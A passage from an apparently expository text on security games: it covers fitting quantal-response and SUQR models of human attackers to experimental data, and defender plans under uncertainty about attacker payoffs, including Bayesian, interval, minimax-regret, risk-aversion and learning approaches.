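$$\log L(\lambda) = \sum_t n_t \log q_t = \lambda \sum_t n_t U_a(t) - n \log \sum_s e^{\lambda U_a(s)}.$$

Its slope is

$$\frac{d \log L}{d\lambda} = \sum_t n_t U_a(t) - n\sum_t q_t U_a(t).$$

The first sum is the total expected payoff of the targets the attackers chose, and the second is the total the model predicts. At the best-fitting λ the two are equal. In the example, the chosen targets had an average expected payoff of 0.08, and the model predicts an average of $0.2\tanh(0.2\lambda)$, so λ is about 2.1.

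The likelihood has a single peak because a more rational attacker chooses better targets. As λ rises, the predicted average rises with it, so it can match the observed average only once. Yang and colleagues show this with the second derivative, which for $n$ attacks is

$$-n \sum_{s<t} q_s q_t \bigl(U_a(s) - U_a(t)\bigr)^2.$$

This is never positive, so a program that climbs the curve from any starting point will reach the top. But if all 100 attackers had chosen target 1, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and there would be no finite estimate. If fewer than half had chosen it, the best allowed value of λ would be 0.

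The second derivative also measures how precisely the defender has estimated λ. In the example the standard error is about 0.55, so the true λ could plausibly lie between 1 and 3.2. Under the nudged plan, with $d = 0.01$, the two targets look almost equally good to the attacker, so she would need about 8,400 attacks to estimate the same λ as precisely. With $d = 0.25$ she would need about 35.

The log-likelihood still has a single peak when summed over several games. Yang and colleagues had 80 people each play 35 games and estimated λ at 0.55 from the resulting 2,800 choices. Because each person made 35 of those choices, the data contain less independent information than 2,800 choices from different people would.

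The SUQR weights are fitted the same way, but with three averages instead of one. At the best fit, the average coverage, reward and penalty of the attacked targets all equal the model's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues show that this likelihood also has no local maximum below the global one, although it is flat along the weight of any feature that does not vary between targets.

Prospect theory is harder to fit because its basic form predicts a single target and gives no probabilities. Yang and colleagues could only count how many players had chosen the predicted target. That count changes in jumps as the parameters vary, so they could not use its slope to search for the best fit, and they tried 320,000 combinations of the four parameters instead.

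Even the best-fitting model can predict poorly. Nguyen and colleagues tested their fitted models on players' choices in 100 other games. A model passed in a game if a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level did not reject its predicted distribution of choices. Quantal response with λ = 0.76 passed in 8 per cent of the games and SUQR in 51 per cent. A version of SUQR that also included the defender's reward and penalty passed in 44 per cent, so the extra parameters didn't help. A correct model would pass in about 95 per cent, so SUQR was detectably wrong in nearly half of the games.

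### Guards and Treasures

Most of these data come from an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", which Yang and colleagues modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The player sees eight gates and knows that three of them have guards. For each gate, the screen shows the chance of a guard and the points the player wins if there is none or loses if there is one. The player then opens one gate.

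Yang and colleagues tested which defender's plan would do best against real people. They computed ten plans for each of seven sets of payoffs, making 70 game instances, and at least 80 people played each one. Every participant played 40 instances in random order and learned the results only at the end, so nobody could adjust after a win or a loss. Participants earned 50 cents plus a bonus of one cent per point, which averaged $1.45 for 28 minutes' play.

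Plans built on quantal response did best overall. They beat the standard solution in six of the seven sets of payoffs and COBRA in five, counting only differences significant at the 10 per cent level. COBRA never beat them significantly. The quantal-response plans also beat the maximin strategy and the basic prospect-theory plan with textbook parameters in all seven sets.

COBRA lost partly because of its cutoff. In one game, a player who attacked a certain gate would gain 1 point for a success and lose 10 for a failure. COBRA treated the gate as a target no player would choose and left it unguarded, so attacking it guaranteed a gain of 1 point. Fourteen per cent of the players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

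Ties between gates were a problem for the standard solution. Its plan for another game made all eight gates worth about 1.65 points to the player, so quantal response predicts that one player in eight will choose each gate, whatever λ is. But 36 per cent chose a gate with coverage of 7 per cent and a prize of only 2 points, while 1 per cent chose a gate with a prize of 7 and a penalty of 8. With the weights that Nguyen and colleagues fitted, SUQR predicts about 46 per cent at the lightly guarded gate, which is much closer. However, it predicts only 2 per cent at a gate with coverage of 59 per cent, a prize of 7 and a penalty of only 2, which 23 per cent of players chose. Some of them may have cared mostly about how little they could lose.

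Yang and colleagues added a bonus for the least covered target because players favoured lightly guarded gates. They tested the addition with another 80 people and four new sets of payoffs. In two of the sets, losing the least covered gate carried a large penalty for the defender, and more than 10 per cent of players chose that gate under the ordinary quantal-response plans. The modified plan covered the gate more heavily, nobody chose it, and the defender did significantly better. In the other two sets, losing the gate did the defender little harm, and changing the plan made little difference.

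### Predicting the crowd but not the person

In the 70 game instances, 67 per cent of players did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff. Quantal response and the standard solution both treat that gate as the most likely choice, so they are wrong equally often when used to predict a single gate. But quantal response predicted the spread of choices much more accurately. Its distance from the actual spread was 0.23, compared with 0.76 for the standard solution, where 0 is a perfect match.

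A fair die shows how both can be true. Someone who gives each face a probability of one sixth is right about the spread of a thousand throws but will guess only about one throw in six correctly. The defender's expected payoff depends on the share of attacks that each target receives, so she can plan from the spread. If she expects only one attack, the same probabilities are still the right basis for her plan, but she cannot tell afterwards whether they were correct.

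The distance measure is somewhat biased towards quantal response. Any forecast that puts all the probability on one gate will be far from the choices of a crowd that splits among eight, even if that gate is the most popular. The defender's earnings are better evidence, and they were also higher with quantal response.

### Does modelling the attacker pay?

In 2012, Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response on more than 100 sets of payoffs, and MATCH did significantly better. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) report in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* that MATCH still did better in the 15 games where quantal response's λ was refitted, although nobody had tuned MATCH's own parameter. They suspected that quantal response did worse because it relied on expected payoff, not because it treated the attacker's choice as random.

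Nguyen and colleagues tested that suspicion by comparing SUQR with MATCH in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 plays. For each comparison they used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the competing plans would differ, and had the same people play against both plans. The counts below include only differences significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Players and game | SUQR better | No clear winner | MATCH better |
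|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, weights from 8 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The result for online workers with eight gates is hard to attribute to chance. The result for experts is much weaker because, if the two methods were equally good, SUQR would still win at least six of nine decided games about a quarter of the time.

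MATCH also improved when it used subjective utility, taken from the behavioural model, in place of expected payoff. This version beat the original in 11 games and lost in 3. When β was also chosen using simulated SUQR attackers, MATCH came close to SUQR, losing 5 games and winning 3. The dispute therefore seems to have been more about which measure of the attacker's preferences to use than about modelling versus robustness, since both methods work better with a measure that describes people's choices well.

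The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. They were only a little closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77. At those values, a gate worth one point less than another attracts 40 per cent as many experts and 46 per cent as many workers. Against the experts, SUQR beat the standard solution in all 22 games, 19 of them significantly, although its weights came from online workers.

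The experts' weights were −11.0 for coverage, 0.54 for reward and 0.35 for penalty. For them, a penalty one point milder offset about 3.2 percentage points of extra coverage, compared with 1.5 for the workers. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a plan based on these weights.

The larger game had 24 gates and nine guards, so average coverage was the same as before. SUQR still had an advantage with the old weights, but a smaller one. Refitting on 388 choices changed the coverage weight from −9.85 to −15.29 and restored most of the lost advantage. An agency that borrows weights from another setting can therefore expect some benefit immediately, and more after refitting them on a few hundred observations of its own.

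Fitting an attacker model by likelihood ignores how much a wrong prediction hurts the defender, so better predictions may not lead to a better defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) describes a way to train the model directly on the defender's payoff from the resulting plan. On the data of Nguyen and colleagues, this gave the defender a higher payoff than fitting the model first and optimising the plan afterwards. The difference was significant with 24 targets and borderline with eight. However, the payoffs came from a model fitted to the players' earlier choices, and no new players faced the new plans.

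### Opportunistic crime and the perception of risk

Abbasi and colleagues compared ten models on the choices of 167 people in their metro game, which had six stations and two patrolling officers. They fitted the models to 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The typical error in the predicted share of moves was 0.196 for perfect rationality, 0.187 for quantal response and 0.175 for the simplest SUQR. The best model, which combined SUQR with prospect theory's treatment of both probabilities and rewards, had an error of 0.164.

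These gains are modest. The best model had significantly smaller errors than quantal response, but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the simplest SUQR. The more elaborate model still scored better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

To estimate the probability weighting, which turned out to be the reverse of prospect theory's, Abbasi and colleagues used the function

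$$f(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma},$$

which can bend either way. Prospect theory leads one to expect a γ below 1, but the fitted values were γ = 1.6 and δ = 3.4. With these, players treated a 5 per cent chance of meeting an officer as about 3 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance as about 47 per cent.

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, found the same shape in a different game, where players chose one of 25 park cells in which to set a snare, while nine rangers each guarded one cell. Ordinary SUQR performed badly on their data. It gave coverage a positive weight, as if poachers were drawn to rangers. The players actually avoided heavily guarded cells but were willing to enter moderately guarded ones. Kar and colleagues prove that, with a positive weight, the defender's best plan is a fixed one that leaves some cells permanently unguarded, which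 is absurd advice. The coverage weight turned negative once they added the curved weighting function.

The problem may lie in the data as well as the model. In the first round, all the players faced a maximin plan, which puts more rangers where there are more animals. Coverage and reward then rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The fitted weight on reward was negative, which is equally implausible. Because the likelihood has a single peak, a program is guaranteed to find the best-fitting weights, but those weights may still make no sense.

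It is unclear why people in these games depart from prospect theory in this direction. Players in the metro game may have learned to disregard small risks, because they made many moves and would seldom have met an officer at a lightly patrolled station. But in the park game the curve had the same shape from the first round, before players could have learned much from experience.

### When attackers differ from one another

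Most of these studies fit one set of numbers to all their players, although individual players may behave very differently. Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016), in *Adversaries Wising Up*, had 191 people play at least 50 moves of the metro game and measured how often each player changed station. The players fell into three groups. Those who moved on at most 10 per cent of turns mostly attacked the best or second-best of the six stations. Those who moved on at least 70 per cent of turns attacked, on average, the third-best. The rest were in between. Players who moved more often attacked stations with lower expected payoffs (a correlation of −0.9).

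In the two-target game, the defender earns less if she fits a single λ to attackers who differ. Suppose half of the attackers have λ = 10 and half choose at random. At $d = 0.1$, about 74 per cent of attacks fall on target 1, and the best-fitting single λ is 2.6. The defender then moves to $d = 0.18$, the best plan for that λ, and expects to earn 2.36 but earns only 1.59, because the random half don't respond to the extra incentive. In this game she should plan only for the λ = 10 half, because the random half add nothing to her expected payoff under any plan. Her best plan is then $d = 0.09$, which earns her 1.94.

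She could not detect the mixture from attacks under one plan, because a single λ fits them perfectly. She would have to change the coverage and observe that the attacks shift less than predicted, or follow the same attackers over several choices.

Researchers have tried to account for differences among attackers by fitting separate SUQR weights to each recorded attack. The defender then plans for either the average over these weights or the worst case among them. In Kar and colleagues' experiments, the averaging version performed worst of all the models tested in every round after the first. A single attack provides very little evidence for estimating an attacker's weights.

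### Repeated play and the SHARP model

Attackers also change over time. In the metro game, the share of players who stayed put grew over the 50 moves, and so did the share of attacks on the best station. A plan that exploits attackers' mistakes may therefore lose value as they gain experience.

Kar and colleagues studied this over weeks by having each group of players return for five rounds, about four days apart. Every group started with the maximin plan, since there were no data yet, and then faced a new plan each round, computed from what the group had done so far. Keeping online workers for that long required reminders, generous deadlines and a bonus for finishing. An average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

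In the second round, every earlier model did significantly worse than staying with maximin would have. In one layout of the park, SUQR with the curved weighting earned −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. In another, the same model took all five rounds to make up the loss. The defender had plenty of data after the first round, but all of it came from one plan, which showed players only a narrow range of coverage. The models were wrong about how people would respond to coverage outside that range.

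The new model, SHARP, starts from SUQR with the curved weighting, then raises the predicted appeal of a cell if attacks on similar cells have succeeded and lowers it if they have failed. It does this by scaling the weights on the cell's features up or down according to a score. For each type of cell that players have seen, the score is successes minus failures, divided by the total number of attacks and averaged over the rounds. For types they have not seen, the model uses the scores of the five most similar types they have seen.

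SHARP also gives the score little influence at first. With five rounds planned, the adjustment has a quarter of its full strength after the first round, a third after the second, half after the third and all of it after the fourth. In the layout where the older model earned −5.26 in round two, SHARP earned −0.10. It beat the other models in every later round and on all the layouts, and it did significantly worse without the gradual start.

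Kar and colleagues justify the adjustment by noting that 75 per cent of players attacked a similar cell in the round after a success, compared with 52 per cent after a failure. Some of this gap may reflect stable preferences instead of learning, since a player who always picks lightly guarded cells will succeed often and keep choosing similar ones. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023) reports that players in a 100-round poaching game, with a bonus of ten cents a point, were also more likely to stay with a site when they had not been caught.

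For an agency, the most useful lesson may be that maximin did well in round two. A defender who has used only one plan should change it gradually, to learn how attackers respond before she relies heavily on a forecast.

### Can paid volunteers stand in for attackers?

The people in these experiments differ from real attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A lost point cost them about a cent, which may be why they gave penalties so little weight. They spent less than a minute on each choice, whereas a terrorist group may plan for months. Their screens showed the exact coverage probabilities, which a real attacker would have to estimate. They also had to attack something, so the experiments can't show whether better coverage would deter an attack altogether.

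Screening also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues removed players who missed the obviously best gate in two trivial games, and most of the other studies had similar checks. These checks are sensible because some online workers click without reading, but they also remove the most careless people from the sample, and real criminals are not screened this way.

In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), people played Guards and Treasures against a talking robot, and what the robot said affected how they played. The sight of an armed patrol can presumably change people's choices too.

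The best evidence for using volunteers comes from the experts. They had professional knowledge of security and still made the same kinds of mistake as the online workers, with coverage, reward and penalty in the same order of importance. But they too were playing for points, and 27 people from one unit are a narrow sample. The results are most believable for attackers who, like the players, choose quickly among many targets for small gains, such as fare dodgers or pickpockets, and least believable for a group that plans one large attack.

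Language models would cost less than human players, but they may be worse substitutes for attackers. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared the two in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models deviated from equilibrium in the same directions as people, but further, and they varied less from one another. After a loss, many models made the same kind of switch more than 60 per cent of the time, while people used a variety of rules. A defender who tested her plan on language models would therefore miss much of the variation among human attackers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to language models by maximum likelihood but does not compare the values with human ones, because the estimate depends on how the opponent's behaviour enters the calculation.

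Analysts borrow the human values of λ anyway. Rahman and colleagues use them for attackers on computer networks and list this as a limitation. A borrowed value has to be converted to the payoff scale of the new game. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), a paper on the market for AI services, puts human estimates at 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The values from Guards and Treasures, 0.55 to 0.91 on payoffs from −10 to 10, become 11 to 18 on that scale. In the two-target game, where the attacker's payoffs run from −1 to 1, they become 5.5 to 9.1. With those values, the best plan puts the guard at target 1 on 37 to 41 per cent of days.

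Yang and colleagues suggest that an agency could start from laboratory values like these, or more cautiously from settings close to the standard solution, and adjust as evidence comes in. In the two-target game, starting close to the standard solution is worse, because the defender gains little from it against attackers who make mistakes and would need thousands of attacks to discover this.

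## Representing uncertainty about what the attacker wants

The defender can learn how attackers respond to payoffs by fitting λ or the SUQR weights, but she still has to supply the payoffs, which are the values to the attacker of success and failure at each target. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) notes that experts have to judge the effect of each attack on lives, property and economic activity, and that their estimates are still very uncertain. Attackers are also varied and secretive (Kiekintveld and Kreinovich, 2011, *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*), so the defender can seldom check these estimates.

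The defender can't avoid uncertainty about what the attacker wants by assuming that he gains whatever she loses, because he may care about publicity or the cost of an attack when she doesn't. Two attackers who agree on the value of every outcome may still choose differently if one of them dislikes risk.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows everything except the attacker's reward $r$ for a success at target 2, which she puts between 0.5 and 1.5. He attacks target 1 as long as

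$$c_2 \ge \frac{1+r}{3+r}.$$

If she knew $r$, she would set $c_2$ at exactly this level and earn $20/(3+r)$, which is 5.71 at $r = 0.5$, 5 at $r = 1$ and 4.44 at $r = 1.5$. These figures assume the usual tie-breaking rule. With any less coverage, he attacks target 2.

### When the attacker doesn't know the defender's preferences

The attacker may know just as little about what the defender wants. This doesn't matter if he can see her coverage plan, but if he can't, he has to predict it, which requires knowing her payoffs.

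In the two-target game with $r = 1$ and simultaneous moves, both sides randomise evenly in equilibrium. If the attacker chooses target 1 with probability $q$, the defender earns $20q - 10$ by guarding target 1 and 0 by guarding target 2, so she is indifferent only at $q = 0.5$. If a capture at target 1 were worth 30 to her instead of 10, the attacker would have to attack it only a quarter of the time to keep her indifferent. An attacker who is wrong about her payoffs will therefore attack in proportions that differ from the equilibrium.

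Korzhyk and colleagues consider this need to know the defender's payoffs much harder to justify than the Stackelberg assumptions. They also show that it matters less for the defender's plan than one might expect. If guards may skip any stop on their rounds, her Stackelberg plan is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move simultaneously, so she can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Her payoff does change, however. An even split is worth 5 to her in the standard solution and 0 in the simultaneous game.

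### Probabilities over attacker types

The oldest way to represent unknown payoffs is to treat them as random. In a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, each possible set of attacker payoffs is a "type", and the defender gives each type θ a probability $\mu(\theta)$. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) sets out the version in which a leader commits first. Each type picks its own best target $t_\theta(c)$, and the defender chooses the coverage $c$ that maximises

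$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, U_d\bigl(t_\theta(c)\bigr).$$

Suppose the defender thinks $r$ is 1 with probability 0.95 and 1.5 with probability 0.05. She can deter both types from target 2 by covering it with probability 5/9, which earns her 4.44. If she keeps covering each target with probability 0.5, she earns 5 from the common type and −5 from the rare one, an average of 4.5. The Bayesian solution is therefore to keep the even split and accept the risk of a −5 payoff. The two plans break even when the rare type has a probability of 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. Few experts could tell a 5 per cent chance from a 6 per cent one. Near the break-even point, the choice hardly affects her average payoff, but it determines whether she risks a payoff of −5.

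The defender's best plan is different when the distribution is smooth. If she thinks $r$ follows a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the even split earns her 0, because half of the possible attackers value target 2 at more than 1 and go there. Her best plan covers target 2 with probability 0.53 and earns about 4.65. If she considers every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely, her best coverage of target 2 is 5/9. In both cases, she would do much worse by planning for the average attacker.

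Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, found the same in larger games. They generated 300 random games in each of three classes, with uniform or bell-shaped distributions over the attacker's payoffs. Treating the average payoffs as the true ones gave poor results in all three classes.

A rational attacker whose payoffs are unknown can look exactly like one who makes mistakes. If the defender's uncertainty about how much he values each target follows the extreme value distribution behind quantal response, the quantal response formula gives her forecast of his choice. The two kinds of attacker differ only over repeated attacks on the same coverage plan, where the rational one keeps choosing the same target and the error-prone one varies his choice.

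Bayesian games are hard to solve because each attacker type can respond differently. With ten types and eight targets there are $8^{10}$, or more than a billion, combinations of responses, and the simplest method solves a linear program for each. Better algorithms avoid most of this work, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Korzhyk and colleagues add that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP. For continuous distributions, the usual approach is to simulate thousands of types, find each one's best target, and add coverage in small steps wherever it helps the defender most.

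### Payoff intervals

Specifying a probability distribution for every payoff may be nearly as hard as specifying the payoffs themselves, especially in counter-terrorism, where there are few past attacks. The interval model needs only a lowest and a highest value for each payoff. The defender then maximises her worst result over all attackers whose payoffs lie within these ranges.

For a given coverage plan, let $v_{\min}(t)$ and $v_{\max}(t)$ be the attacker's expected payoff at target $t$ when all his payoffs there are at their lowest and at their highest. He can always get at least $R = \max_t v_{\min}(t)$, so he might attack any target in the set

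$$\Lambda(c) = \{t : v_{\max}(t) \ge R\}.$$

The defender solves

$$\max_c \min_{t \in \Lambda(c)} U_d(t).$$

Kiekintveld and colleagues solve this by choosing a trial payoff $D$ and computing the least coverage that would guarantee it. Each target needs enough coverage either to give the defender at least $D$ if the attacker chooses it, or to keep it out of Λ. The coverage needed to keep a target out of Λ depends on $R$, so the algorithm tries each target in turn as the one that sets $R$, and gives each of the others the smaller of the two amounts. If the guards can provide the total coverage, the algorithm tries a higher $D$, and otherwise a lower one.

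The algorithm's running time grows as $n^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of targets and $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance. In tests, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time a standard mixed-integer program took to solve games with 300.

In the two-target game, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 gives coverage of 5/9 at target 2 and a guaranteed payoff of 4.44. But if $r$ is even slightly above the interval, say 1.51, the attacker goes to target 2 and the defender's payoff drops to −4.44. Raising the upper limit to 2 would have lowered her guaranteed payoff by only 0.44, so in this game it is better to set the interval too wide than too narrow.

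That advice doesn't apply to every game. With many targets and wide intervals, nearly every target could be the attacker's favourite, and the plan approaches the maximin strategy. The model also treats each payoff separately, so it protects against combinations of errors that may be very unlikely. It has the same kind of cutoff as COBRA, which, without anchoring, is a special case of the interval model with intervals of equal width at all targets.

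Intervals can also be a quick substitute for a distribution. Kiekintveld and colleagues centred each interval on the mean payoff and made its width proportional to the standard deviation. The resulting plans did better than simulation when the payoffs were uniformly distributed and slightly worse when they followed bell curves. However, the researchers tried eight widths for each setting and reported the best. An agency can do the same only if it has a distribution to test the widths against.

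### Minimax regret

A worst-case plan can waste guards on a target where they do little good. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues illustrate this with three targets and one guard. The attacker's reward at each target could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and his penalty anywhere from −4 to 0, so he might attack any of them.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Coverage, worst-case plan | Coverage, minimax regret |
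|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Target 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The worst-case plan keeps the guard at target 1, where the guard improves the defender's payoff by only 1 point, compared with the 11 points it would add at target 2.

They propose minimising the defender's regret instead. For a coverage plan $c$, let $v(c, P)$ be her payoff when the attacker has payoffs $P$ and responds optimally. The maximum regret of $c$ is

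$$\text{MR}(c) = \max_{P} \max_{c'} \bigl(v(c', P) - v(c, P)\bigr),$$

where $P$ ranges over the intervals, and the defender chooses the plan that makes this as small as possible. In the example, maximum regret falls from 11 to 6.2. Her worst possible payoff also falls, from −6 to −6.66, which seems a small price.

In the two-target game the two criteria agree. The last column of this table uses the two-type distribution, with $r = 1$ in 95 per cent of cases and 1.5 in the rest.

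| Coverage of target 2 | Payoff, $r = 0.5$ | Payoff, $r = 1$ | Payoff, $r = 1.5$ | Maximum regret | Average, two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 5.71 | −5.71 | −5.71 | 11.43 | −5.71 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 1.27 | 4.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.71 | 0 |

Coverage of 5/9 gives the defender both the best guaranteed payoff and the smallest maximum regret. She loses so much from an attack on target 2 that risking one for a slightly higher payoff at target 1 is not worthwhile under either criterion.

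Regret takes much longer to compute, because the program must compare each plan with the best alternative for every possible set of payoffs. The method of Nguyen and colleagues starts with a short list of cases, each a set of payoffs and an alternative plan. It finds the defender's best plan against that list, adds the case that would cause that plan the most regret, and repeats until no new case is worse than those already listed. This took about ten minutes for 50 targets on a desktop computer of the time. With 20 targets, the plan was within 5 per cent of the optimum after nine rounds, so an agency can stop early.

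Regret also has a drawback for public decisions. It measures a plan against what the defender could have done with perfect knowledge, so a plan chosen to minimize regret may allow a worse disaster to avoid missed opportunities. A police chief who has to answer for the disaster may reasonably prefer the worst-case plan.

### Asking experts about the payoffs that matter

If the remaining regret is too large, the defender can pay for better estimates, and she should buy those that could change her plan. Nguyen and colleagues have an expert say whether a payoff is above or below the midpoint of its interval, which halves the interval. In the two-target game, asking whether $r$ exceeds 1 lowers maximum regret from 1.27 whatever the answer. If the answer is no, an even split now guarantees 5 and maximum regret falls to 0.71. If the answer is yes, coverage stays at 5/9 and maximum regret falls to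 0.56.

In their procedure, each question covers both the reward and the penalty at one target, so there are four possible answers. The most thorough strategy calculates the maximum regret after each possible answer and picks the target with the largest average reduction. It did best in simulated games with five targets, but it took about 20 times as long as the others and was too slow to test with 20 targets. A faster strategy assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs now causing the most regret. With 20 targets, it reduced regret significantly faster than asking about targets at random and took only 8 per cent longer to run.

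The procedure assumes that every answer is correct. But experts make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently removes the true payoff from the interval. An agency could reduce this risk by cutting off less than half of the interval after each answer, but it would then need to ask more questions.

### Attackers who dislike risk

Most security games assume that the attacker is risk-neutral, so a 50 per cent chance of 2 points is worth the same to him as 1 point for certain. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites studies that found terrorist groups, including Al Qaeda, to be risk-averse. The finding applies to the planners, who have limited resources, not to the people they send on attacks.

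Their example shows how much this can matter. An attacker loses 1 if he fails at either target, gains 1 if he succeeds at target 1, and gains 2 if he succeeds at target 2. The defender gets 1 for capturing him at either target, −1 if he attacks target 2 when it is unguarded, and a disastrous payoff, say −100, if he attacks target 1 when it is unguarded.

The standard solution covers target 1 with probability 0.4 and target 2 with probability 0.6. Both targets are worth 0.2 to a risk-neutral attacker, and the defender assumes he will choose target 2. A risk-averse attacker prefers a 60 per cent chance of winning 1 to a 40 per cent chance of winning 2, so he attacks target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is −59.6. If she covers target 1 slightly more than half the time, target 2 has both the larger prize and the better odds. Any attacker who prefers more to less will then choose target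 2, and her payoff is about 0.

The defender rarely knows how risk-averse an attacker is. Qian and colleagues allow for every utility function that rises with the payoff, gets no steeper as the payoff grows, and is zero at zero. For each coverage plan, they find all the targets that would be best for the attacker under at least one such function. They then choose the plan that gives the defender the best worst case over those targets. Only the function's values at the payoffs in the game matter, so a simple linear test determines whether a target belongs to the set. Their algorithm solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes, while a more direct formulation took about 15 minutes with three targets. The algorithm can also handle risk-seeking attackers, which some criminals may be.

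Payoff intervals are a poor way to represent uncertainty about the attacker's risk aversion, because they let the attacker's values at different targets vary independently. Suppose two targets each have coverage of 0.5, one with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −2, the other with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −1. No degree of risk aversion would make an attacker prefer the first, but if each payoff can vary by one point in either direction, the interval model implies that the attacker might choose either target.

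In simulations with 50 targets, the plan for risk-averse attackers did best, followed by the interval plan, the maximin strategy and the standard solution. This order is unsurprising because the simulated attackers had exactly the kind of preferences the best plan allowed for. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's attitude to risk makes no difference to the defender's plan, because a risk-neutral attacker already chooses the worst target for her and no other attacker can harm her more. In the two-target game with $r = 1.5$, risk aversion would even help her. At coverage of 5/9, a risk-neutral attacker is indifferent between the targets, while a risk-averse one prefers target 1, where he is less likely to meet the guard.

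### Learning payoffs from attacks

A defender who faces repeated attacks can infer the attacker's payoffs from the targets he chooses. If she splits coverage evenly in the two-target game, he attacks target 2 if $r$ is more than 1 and target 1 otherwise, so she learns from his choice whether $r$ is more than 1. The best coverage lies between 3/7 and 5/9, and each attack can halve that range, so seven attacks would determine it to within 0.001. This assumes that he always chooses his best target and does not fake his preferences.

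*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, describes a method that works for any number of targets. The coverage plans that lead to an attack on a given target form a convex region, a shape with no dents or holes. The defender can test whether a plan is in the region by using it and seeing where the attacker goes, and a random walk inside the region leads her to the best plan in it. To find the regions, she leaves unguarded any target the attacker has not yet attacked. If he never attacks it even then, she has no reason to guard it. The number of attacks this method needs grows only polynomially with the number of targets, while the number needed by an earlier method could grow exponentially.

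The number of observations needed grows polynomially with the number of targets, $n$, but it still grows quickly. Searching one region takes on the order of $n^{4.5}$ observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is more than 11,000 for eight targets. A defender could conceivably collect that many observations of fare evasion or attacks on a computer network, but not of bombings.

An experiment can also risk a loss greater than the information is worth. Suppose the defender switches from the safe plan, with coverage of 5/9, to an even split. If $r$ is at most 1, she gains 0.56 on this attack and on each later one. If it is more than 1, she gets −5 instead of 4.44, a loss that would take 17 such gains to make up. Whether she should try depends on how likely each outcome is and how many more attacks she expects. Blum and colleagues give an example in which one attack would reveal the attacker's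 type, but a wrong guess would lose the defender so much that she should play safe for the whole game and never learn it. They describe a tree-search method for weighing such risks when she has probabilities for the types.

The learning problem changes when many attackers come one after another. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) distinguishes learning what an attacker wants from learning how common each known type is. Rare types need not slow either kind of learning. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) describes an algorithm that ignores types with very small probabilities, and proves that this reduces the leader's payoff only slightly.

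Blum and colleagues also present an algorithm that needs no probabilities at all. It works for any sequence of attackers drawn from $k$ known types, even if an opponent chose the sequence to cause trouble. Over $T$ attacks, its total regret compared with the best fixed plan is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{T n^2 k \log(nk)},$$

provided the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. Regret per attack therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, eight targets and five types, the formula falls to 0.1 per attack only after more than 100,000 attacks, ignoring constant factors. If she sees only which target he attacked, the bound is weaker still. These are worst-case guarantees, and she may well learn faster in practice. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) extends this line of work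 to attacks whose intensity changes over time.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge: both sides know the payoffs, or at least the probabilities of the types, and each knows that the other knows them, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) drops this assumption and advises only one side. The defender uses her own probabilities for everything she doesn't know about the attacker, whether or not he would agree with them.

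To forecast his choice, she draws a possible set of utilities and beliefs for him from her probabilities and works out which attack would be best for an attacker who held them. She repeats this many times for each defence $d$ she is considering. The share of draws in which attack $a$ comes out best is her forecast $p(a \mid d)$, and she chooses the defence that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a \mid d)\, U_d(d, a).$$

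The draws can also cover how the attacker thinks. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a defender who assigns a probability of one third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who responds as if the defender did not think strategically.

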